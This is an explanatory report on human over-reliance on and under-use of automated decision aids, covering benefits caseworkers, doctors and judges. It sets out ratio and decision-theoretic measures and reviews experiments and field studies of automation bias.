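| Who was right at first | Claims | What the caseworker does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 740 | Keeps her answer | 740 |
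| Only the system | 160 | Switches in 120 | 120 |
| Only the caseworker | 60 | Holds firm in 30 | 30 |
| Neither | 40 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 890 |

Her switching ratio is 120/160, or 75%, and her holding ratio is 30/60, or 50%. The software helps her a good deal, since she would have got only 800 claims right without it. But the software alone would have got 900 right, so the agency would have made slightly fewer mistakes without her.

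Her manager normally sees only that the caseworker's final decision matches the recommendation in 930 claims, so she agrees with the software 93% of the time and overrides it 7% of the time. Two colleagues could have these same figures but differ widely in how many claims they get right. The first switches to the software's answer in 150 of the 160 claims where only the software was right, and keeps her own answer in all 60 where only she was right. She never over-relies, and gets 950 claims right. The second switches in only 90 of the 160 claims where the software was right, but also in all 60 where she was right, and gets 830 right.

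Over-reliance occurs among the recommendations that the caseworker accepted, so rechecking her overrides would not help the manager much. Rechecking all 930 accepted recommendations would uncover 70 mistakes. In 30 of them, she had the right answer before she switched to the software's wrong one, and in the other 40 she had already made the same mistake herself. Nobody can tell these two groups apart without her first answers.

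### Reading the two ratios together

A high holding ratio can be a sign of good judgement or of stubbornness. A caseworker who never changes her mind has a holding ratio of 100% and a switching ratio of zero. One who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have a switching ratio of about 30% and a holding ratio of about 70%. For anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, the two ratios add up to about 100%. Those of the caseworker in the example add up to 125%, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

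This sum changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among participants who saw only the advice, the switching ratio was 30% and the holding ratio 72%. The researchers took the second figure to mean that people were fairly good at recognising wrong advice. But these people mostly kept their first answer whether the program was right or wrong, switching in 30% of the cases where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong.

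A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the program. Their ratios were 39% and 69%, which add up to 108%. The highlighting may therefore have helped people a little to tell good advice from bad, although the rise in the switching ratio was only just statistically significant.

Some researchers measure appropriate reliance with a single figure, which can mislead. If a system is right more often than its users when they disagree, the figure will usually rise when people simply follow the system more. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a figure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people follow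 the advice somewhat more often, but did not measurably improve their ability to tell when it was wrong.

### What could a perfect reasoner have done?

It would be unfair to expect a caseworker to reach 100% on both ratios. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random ones, which do not. Suppose nothing in the files indicates who is right in the 220 claims where the caseworker and the software disagree. The software is right in 160 of them, so her best policy is to follow it every time. She would then get 900 claims right, but her holding ratio would be zero. All 60 of her mistakes in these disagreements would count as over-reliance, though she could not have done better.

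Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. She sees the case, the person's first answer and the system's advice, and knows how often the answer and the advice are each right in cases of that kind. She chooses the one with the better expected result, but makes mistakes too because she does not know the correct answer.

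For example, suppose that in 70 of the 220 disagreements the file contains a letter from the claimant that the software cannot read.

| | Only the system right | Only the caseworker right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in the file | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| No letter | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 160 | 60 | 220 |

The ideal decision-maker keeps the caseworker's answer when there is a letter and follows the software when there is none. She makes 45 + 135 = 180 correct decisions this way, which brings her total to 920 with the 740 claims that both the caseworker and the software got right. Even she has a switching ratio of only 84% and a holding ratio of 75%.

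Guo and colleagues call her score the rational benchmark, *R*. The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always following either the caseworker or the software, whichever is better on average. Here that is the software, with 900. Combining the caseworker's judgement with the software's can add at most the difference between *R* and *R*₀, which is 20 claims.

They then define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the system. Someone over-relies if her level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower. The ideal level is 150/220, or 68%. The real caseworker also follows the software in 150 of the 220 disagreements, so by this definition she neither over-relies nor under-relies on it. She still makes 30 more mistakes than the ideal decision-maker, because she follows the software on the wrong claims.

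To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues calculate *R*ₘ, the score that the ideal decision-maker would get if she had to follow the system exactly as often as the real person did. If *B* is the real person's score, then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Discrimination here means telling good advice from bad, not unfair treatment. The caseworker follows the software as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so *R*ₘ is 920 and her reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is (920 − 890)/20, or 1.5. A colleague who accepts every recommendation has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. The colleague over-relies but still gets 900 claims right, ten more than the caseworker, whose level of reliance matches the ideal.

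The colleague should follow the software less often, but the caseworker needs to know that it cannot read letters. Telling the caseworker to be more sceptical would probably do little good, and might do harm if she began to reject sound recommendations.

The framework also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings, because the same person can reject a system's correct advice in some cases and accept its wrong advice in others. People who work with a system often do better than they would alone but worse than the system would alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But many of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

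Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from an American law school admission test with advice from a program about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that over-reliance had stopped explanations from helping. Participants followed the advice more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

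The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to calculate from real data, because the same case seldom recurs often enough to show how often the person and the system are each right. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the answers in each experiment as if they revealed the true probabilities. This gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight and can make real people look worse than they are. A more cautious calculation, which grouped similar cases, led to the same conclusions. The method also assumes that the final answer must be either the person's or the system's, so it does not suit a judge who can choose a sentence between the two.

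### One caseworker, several rates of over-reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person had first thought, and another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The choice of measure greatly affects the caseworker's result.

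| Definition of over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all wrong advice that she ends up accepting | (30 + 40)/100 | 70% |
| Share of wrong advice she gives in to when she was right at first | 30/60 | 50% |
| Right answers she changes to wrong ones, as a share of all disagreements | 30/220 | 14% |
| Following the system more often than the ideal decision-maker would | 68% against 68% | None |

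The third definition comes from the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review. If the people in two studies all behaved exactly like this caseworker, the result could still be 70% in one study and 14% in the other, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the second group was much more careful.

The remaining two experiments measured how strongly the system dominates the decision, whether it helps or harms. By this measure, someone who drops a wrong answer for the system's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", but the other two approaches count the same switch as appropriate. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) adds that this approach uses odds ratios instead of percentages, which makes comparison even harder.

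Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, reported in 16 experiments, while 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. An experimenter who measures only over-reliance can mistake general distrust for an improvement, because people who reject all advice never accept wrong advice.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used members of the public or people paid to do small tasks online, and many gave them tasks outside their expertise. These participants may have little to lose from a mistake and no training to help them notice one. Their ratios are therefore a poor guide to those of a radiologist or an experienced caseworker, which could be higher or lower.

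Nearly all the measures require a question with a known right answer. They do not suit the Home Office's asylum summaries, because a summary gives officials no recommendation to accept or reject. To measure over-reliance on a summary, an experimenter could ask officials to decide some cases from the transcript and others from the summary, but would then need a way to establish which decisions were right.

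### When is reliance legally or morally wrong?

The ratios and benchmarks define inappropriate reliance statistically, as reliance that leads to more mistakes, or more serious ones, than necessary. Reliance may also be unlawful even when it produces the right result. An official who accepted a Robodebt calculation for someone with a perfectly steady income would have reached the correct figure, but without the proof that the law required.

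An official can also lawfully follow wrong advice if she considers the evidence properly and makes an honest mistake. The legal test is often whether she was free to decide otherwise and used that freedom. The Houston judge doubted that the hearing officers had this freedom, and that doubt would have applied equally if the scores had been accurate.

Whether an operator deserves blame for following a system depends on what she did with the evidence available to her. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak and a strong form. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the system without looking at evidence against it that she could easily have checked, which they regard as a kind of negligence. In strong automation bias, she knows of the evidence but defers to the system anyway, treating its judgement as better than her own simply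 because it comes from the system. They argue that such deference undermines her autonomy and her duty to use human judgement when a lot is at stake.

The caseworker in the earlier example refused a correct claim although the payslips were in order. This is weak automation bias if she never opened the payslips, and strong automation bias if she read them, thought the claim was correct and refused it anyway because she trusted the computer over her own judgement. It is neither if the payslips were in an archive that takes a week to search, or if she had two minutes for each file, because Jovchevski and colleagues require that the operator could reasonably have found and understood the contrary evidence. When she could not, the blame shifts to whoever designed her job.

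She might also have refused the claim because her manager questions every override. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias either, since she may not trust the software at all. They mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk scores predict behaviour well, but preferred to use them because this reduced the risk to themselves. The agency's records would look the same in all these versions of the story, but more training would help in only some of them.

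An operator who is unsure of her own judgement may be sensible to defer, which is an obvious objection to the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, especially when people cannot check a system's work and it is much more reliable than they are. But they describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, while the system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system was trained on too few people who live on short-term work, yet he defers because it has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that if his decision proves wrong, it was biased, however little he trusted himself.

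The example is convincing, but the condition that the decision must prove wrong seems unnecessary. The officer ignored a specific reason to distrust the system in this case, which was a mistake even if the applicant would later have defaulted.

The same problem affects their best medical evidence. In a study by Rosbach and others, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, they dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from the AI, which made the result better in 29 cases and worse in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 as strong automation bias. These are 7% of all estimates but 57% of the switches. Some of them may have been reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Switching made estimates worse more often than better, so the experts were probably not very good at choosing when to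 defer, but the totals cannot show in which cases they were biased.

Experiments in which people decide before seeing the advice may also underestimate the weak form, because participants have to look at the evidence first. In an ordinary office, the recommendation is already on the screen, and people may rely on it more. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of a study on predicting rearrest supports this concern. People who made their own prediction first came closer to the ideal reliance level than people who saw the advice together with the case, although they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

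### Why deployed systems seldom record a first judgement

In many offices, operators see a case only because the system flagged it. A fraud investigator who opens a flagged claim already knows that the software marked it as suspicious, so it is too late to ask what she would have thought without the flag. The agency could mix in unflagged claims and hide the flags until she has decided, but she would then spend much of her time on claims that need no investigation.

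Even where the output can be hidden, deciding twice takes longer, and organisations often buy such software to save time. Staff may also dislike having their first answers on file. The caseworker in the example was wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and she might reasonably worry about what her manager would do with that figure. The agency has a legal worry too, because a log showing that she had first correctly approved 30 claims and then refused them after seeing the recommendation would be very useful to the claimants' lawyers.

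An agency could limit the cost by recording first judgements for a random sample of claims. The sample would have to be fairly large, because only 60 of the 1,000 claims in the example count towards the holding ratio. With 60 claims, a measured ratio of 50% is compatible with a true ratio between about 37% and 63%. A sample of 200 claims would contain about 12 that count, and the range would widen to between 22% and 78%. The agency would also have to pay someone to establish the right answer in every claim where the caseworker and the software disagreed, without telling that person what the software had recommended.

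DWP avoids part of the problem by hiding the risk score from its staff, but the staff also lose any help the score might have given them.

Even a recorded first judgement may not be independent of the system. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of an AI tool could affect what people answered before they saw its advice. A caseworker who has used the software for a year may have learned to suspect whatever it usually flags. Her first answers would then agree with it more often, and the ratios would leave out those cases. To detect this, the agency would need to compare her first answers with those of colleagues who had never used the software.

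## What do experiments show about automation bias?

Experiments allow comparisons that an agency can rarely make, because researchers know the right answers, can choose when the system will be wrong, and can give the same cases to people who have no system. In most such experiments, wrong advice leads some people to make mistakes they would have avoided alone. How often this happens depends on the task and how reliable the advice is. In some recent studies, professionals lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

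### The simulated flight

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended what to do. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events.

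Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then failed to announce six events, and in six other cases gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments.

Students without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 41%. Besides these omission errors, students with the aid made commission errors, following 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

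Even so, students with the aid did better overall.

| | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gave the students about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right (0.13 per event) and about six fewer on the events it got wrong (0.52 per event). At those rates, it would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. The true limit may be higher, because students would probably notice that such an aid was unreliable and check it more.

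The participants were students earning course credit, not pilots, and their mistakes put no one in danger. Skitka found the same bias in a second experiment with 144 other students, who missed 31% of unannounced events and followed 54% of wrong instructions. Giving the pilot a co-pilot did not significantly reduce the missed events. Professionals also miss events. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis by Goddard (2012), cites an aviation study by Mosier and others with an omission rate of 55%.

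### Wrong readings of heart traces

Most later experiments come from medicine, where a computer typically gives a doctor advice on a single case. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed this research in *Automation bias* (2011), and Goddard's thesis gives the figures behind their best-known result. That result combines four experiments that compared clinicians who saw wrong computer output with clinicians who did not. In three of them, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In the fourth, nurses checked medication orders for mistakes.

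When shown wrong computer output, the clinicians made the corresponding mistake in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) without it. After weighting the four experiments, Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

The 42% is as important as the 26% because many of these traces were hard to read, and a doctor who agreed with the computer's mistake might well have made it anyway. Without a comparison group, a researcher could have attributed all 231 mistakes to the computer, although it caused mistakes in only about 12 of every 100 cases. The nursing experiment fits less well with the others because it compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones and involved no advice on a diagnosis. Leaving it out would barely change the combined result.

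Four other studies asked clinicians for an answer before and after they consulted a computer. In 6% to 11% of cases, the clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one. Clinicians also corrected many of their mistakes after the consultation. In one study, they improved from 29% correct to 50%, although they abandoned a right answer in 7% of cases. In another, answers changed from wrong to right in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%.

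### Is multitasking necessary?

A systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even when people had only one task. These tasks usually involved diagnosis, and the advice was hard to check. Researchers who studied cockpits and control rooms had tended to think that the bias arises only when people do several things at once. A student chasing a target with a joystick, for example, has an obvious reason to leave the gauges to the computer.

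The evidence that automation bias can occur without multitasking matters for the benefits agency, whose caseworkers take one claim at a time. Someone reading an electrocardiogram also has one case and all the evidence in front of her, but to check the computer's reading she has to interpret the trace herself. A caseworker checking a fraud score may have to reconcile six months of payslips with a bank statement. Lyell and Coiera suggest that mental effort matters more than the number of tasks. They also warn that few studies tested the bias against a comparison group, so their review is better evidence that the bias can occur without multitasking than of how much multitasking adds to it.

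### The mammography experiment and what followed

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

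| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. The gaps are larger than the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably helped some radiologists who would otherwise have been wrong. To measure the harm alone, the researchers would have needed the same radiologists' unaided ratings. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from one.

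Later studies have used working systems that make real mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study, the tumour-cell experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. Experts made estimates without the AI and then, at least two weeks later, with it. They did better overall with the AI, but in 7% of estimates they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is close to the 6% to 11% in the older medical studies.

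An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common DNA test. If the true figure is 30% and an expert lowers her estimate from 27% to 24% after seeing the AI's estimate of 20%, this counts as automation bias, although she has moved by only three points. A change from 90% to 60% does not count, because both answers are above 25%. Some of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency, because there was a long gap between the two rounds and people often give slightly different estimates when they see an image again. No group repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens.

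The experts assessed half the images under time pressure. Hurrying did not make them switch to a wrong answer more often, but the wrong answers they switched to were further from the truth.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can explain a diagnosis fluently, which might make a wrong one more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on using such models and judging their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

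Reviewers marked the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each had seen. Doctors given unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the group given flawed advice must have scored about 28 points lower on the three with planted errors. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been even larger, because only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

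The Pakistani trial had no group of doctors working without the model. If unaided doctors would have scored 73%, the same as the group given flawed advice, then that advice did no harm on balance, and the difference between the groups comes from the help the other group received. If they would have scored 80%, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy well below that level. Harm in the Pakistani trial is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

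Newer models have replaced ChatGPT-4o, but this matters little for how doctors respond to the errors in the experiment, because the researchers wrote those errors themselves. It matters more for how often doctors will encounter errors. The problem is still current. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with ChatGPT-5.1, again planted errors in three of six recommendations to test a warning signal.

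### When the system cites its sources

Developers often try to make a language model easier to check by having it cite its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use such a model. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and answers questions with links to what it finds. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions without help. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's mistakes.

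The doctors improved from 70.8% correct to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice from CORA. Their switching ratio was 64% and their holding ratio 65%, a total of 129%, so these doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They seem to have relied largely on looking at the sources to do this.

| Did the doctor judge that a source supported CORA's answer? | CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched | CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor held firm |
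|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues regard the 35% as a safety risk, because doctors who thought that a source backed a wrong answer usually gave up their own right one. But the doctors had good reason to trust the sources. There were 144 cases in which a doctor and CORA disagreed, one of them was right, and the doctor thought that a source backed CORA's answer. CORA was right in 121 of these cases and the doctor in 23. Someone who did not know the answers would do well to follow CORA in all 144 cases, but would still make 23 mistakes that look like over-reliance.

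The doctors erred far more often by keeping their own answers than by switching to CORA's. They kept 61 wrong answers when CORA had the right one, and gave up 17 right answers for CORA's wrong ones. By the study's figures, CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of cases, more often than the doctors who used it. Even when the doctors disagreed with CORA and saw no support for its answer in the sources, CORA was right twice as often as they were.

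The study cannot show whether citing sources makes people rely on a system more, because every doctor saw the sources. The doctors also decided for themselves whether the sources supported an answer, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it. The 35% and the 92% are each based on about two dozen decisions. The study does suggest that a link to a real document is a poor safeguard if the reader can misread the document in the same way as the machine.

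### Good advice that people ignore

Other trials also suggest that doctors make too little use of a good system. In one published in 2024, 50 doctors worked on written cases, some with only conventional resources and others with a language model as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors who had the model may have distrusted its answers, or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. In a 2026 trial by Everett and others, doctors improved whether they consulted AI before or after forming their own opinion, but did not clearly beat the AI alone, as *AI Consilium* (2026) reports.

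The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining people and AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. It led to losses on decision tasks and gains on tasks such as writing text.

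A shortfall of this kind is evidence against the assumption that adding a person to a good system must improve its decisions. It does not show that people were too trusting, since they may have kept their own wrong answers as well as given up right ones.

Some people reject a system because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. One task was to forecast how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. They apparently forgave a person's errors more easily than a model's.

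In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked participants to make estimates, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and let them revise their answers after seeing advice. Participants moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

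The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Dietvorst's participants had watched the model fail, while most of Logg's had no feedback on the algorithm's errors. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose one forecaster for a whole series, while Logg's could take a little advice each time. A caseworker's situation differs from both, because she gets a score on every claim, cannot switch the scoring off and may never learn when a score was wrong. She therefore has little chance to develop the aversion that Dietvorst observed.

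Moving towards advice is not a mistake in itself. Researchers measure the movement by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 100, is advised 140 and settles on 120, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That is about right if the adviser is as good as she is and judges independently. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people on average moved only about 30% of the way towards the advice, and a study of cancer risk in which family doctors moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. The pathologists in their own study gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate. Whether that was too much depends on whether the AI's estimates or the pathologists' were more accurate.

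### Do people defer to software, or to advice that suits them?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants judged teachers using a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a legal article, explains that people did not follow the prediction more often in any of the experiments when they believed it came from an algorithm. In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, participants followed the algorithm less than the expert.

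The second experiment also tested selective adherence. In one group, the teacher with the lowest score had a traditionally Moroccan name. Participants, all members of the public, were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher belonged to this negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference, so a prejudiced person could use either to justify a biased decision.

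The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made them more alert to discrimination by algorithms. That would also explain why they trusted the algorithm less. But the civil servants may have recognised that they were being tested for prejudice, and people who know this tend to be careful. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the experiment in a country without a recent scandal, or examine decisions that officials made before anyone was studying them.

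These results are weaker evidence against automation bias than they appear. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from software with the same advice from a person. If people follow wrong advice from either source equally often, the second comparison will show no difference, even though the software still misleads them. The Dutch experiments do cast doubt on the idea that people defer more to computers than to other people.

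Even if an agency's staff trust software no more than they trust a colleague, a software error can mislead far more of them. A colleague who is wrong about foreign payslips misleads the few people who ask her, while a program with the same fault can mislead every caseworker in the country on the same day.

### From the laboratory to the office

Many researchers plant far more errors than a useful system would make, because they need enough bad advice to study how people respond to it.

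| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 40 students with the aid | 12% | Planted |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% after the first ten cases | Planted |
| Pakistani trial, flawed-advice group | 22 doctors | 50% | Planted |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors | 12.5% | The system's own mistakes |

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) is at the other extreme. It included a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or about 2%. In 12 of those 120 readings, a pathologist adopted the model's mistake and did worse as a result. That is about one in 440 of all readings.

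The harm from over-reliance is the product of several numbers:

right answers lost = cases × share of wrong advice × share of those the person would get right alone × share in which she gives in

In the earlier example, the caseworker had 1,000 claims and software that was wrong on 100 of them. Alone, she would have got 60 of those 100 right, but she accepted the software's wrong answer on half of the 60, so she lost 30 right answers. If the software were wrong half the time, like the advice in the Pakistani trial, she would lose 150. If it were as accurate as the lung model, she would lose six.

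The last number in the product may change, though. Goddard's thesis cites research in which people monitored automation less carefully when it was highly reliable and stayed alert when it was less reliable. A caseworker whose software makes only two mistakes per 100 claims may stop looking for them. If she then gives in every time, she loses 12 right answers instead of six. That is still fewer than the 30 she lost with the worse software, but her check no longer stops any mistakes. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore overstate the total harm and understate how often people miss an individual error.

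It is harder to say how much the stakes matter. Decisions about written cases don't affect real patients, so a doctor who could harm someone may check more carefully than a volunteer. But she may also face interruptions and have only eight minutes per case, instead of the twelve and a half that the Pakistani trial allowed. Volunteers also know that somebody is studying their decisions, which probably makes them more careful than they would be in ordinary practice. Over-reliance could therefore be more or less common in practice than in the experiments, none of which measures the combined effect of these differences.

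Expertise usually reduces the harm from bad automated advice, but it can also reduce the benefit from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood disorders but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. Goddard's review likewise found that inexperienced users tended to be misled more often, but in some studies also improved the most. Before taking automated advice away from its newest staff because they follow bad advice more often, an agency would therefore need to compare the mistakes the advice prevents with the ones it causes.

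Almost all of this evidence comes from aviation and medicine. A doctor can check the computer's reading against a trace or an image, and usually has years of training in doing so. A benefits caseworker may see only a score, with nothing to check it against, which by Lyell and Coiera's account should make over-reliance more likely. But she may also know the claimant, which should reduce the risk. The Dutch experiments are the closest to her work, but they used short invented cases about teachers, while she deals with thousands of real claims.

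Finally, advice that helps on average can harm particular people. The imagined caseworker corrected 120 mistakes with the software's help and gave up 30 right answers. Suppose all 30 concerned people who are paid in cash, because the software treats irregular deposits as undeclared income, and only five of the corrections did. Using the software then leaves those people with 25 fewer correct decisions and everyone else with 115 more. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the effect. A planted error in a single case cannot reproduce this kind of harm, which comes from the same mistake repeatedly affecting the same people.

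## How do officials and professionals use these systems at work?

People override these systems far more often in some workplaces than in others. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners overrode about a third of their software's most urgent warnings about children at risk. Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than one in a hundred of the profiles a computer assigned to unemployed people. These rates alone do not show who used the software well. The most informative studies compare decisions made before and after a system was introduced, or compare cases where staff saw a score with similar cases where they did not.

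### Judges and risk scores

Kentucky courts have scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011 the state began to recommend that judges release defendants with low or moderate scores without cash bail. According to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only four. Judges mostly used their discretion to be stricter than the recommendation.

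Judges also used the score unevenly. The economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants widened after the change. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises the two reasons Albright found. Judges in whiter counties complied more often, which would widen the gap across the state even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took a moderate score to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. This looks like selective adherence, although some judges may have had evidence that the score left out.

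In later work on Kentucky, Albright asked why a recommendation should matter to judges who already have the score. The recommendation adds no information about the defendant, so it should not affect judges who only want a better prediction. But it may protect a judge from blame if someone she releases commits a crime. Albright compared cases with and without a lenient recommendation and found that the recommendation made judges more lenient. Judges may therefore follow a recommendation without changing their view of the defendant.

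Virginia's judges departed from risk scores partly because they had a different aim. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how felony sentences changed after the state gave judges scores for defendants' risk of reoffending. Judges imposed longer sentences on people with higher scores and shorter ones on people with lower scores. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

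*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* explains this partly by the judges' leniency towards young defendants, who were at high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. A researcher who counts only reoffending will record this leniency as a mistake, but a judge may have understood the risk and thought something else mattered more. In the 2024 published version, Stevenson and Doleac again found signs that judges had other objectives, and no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

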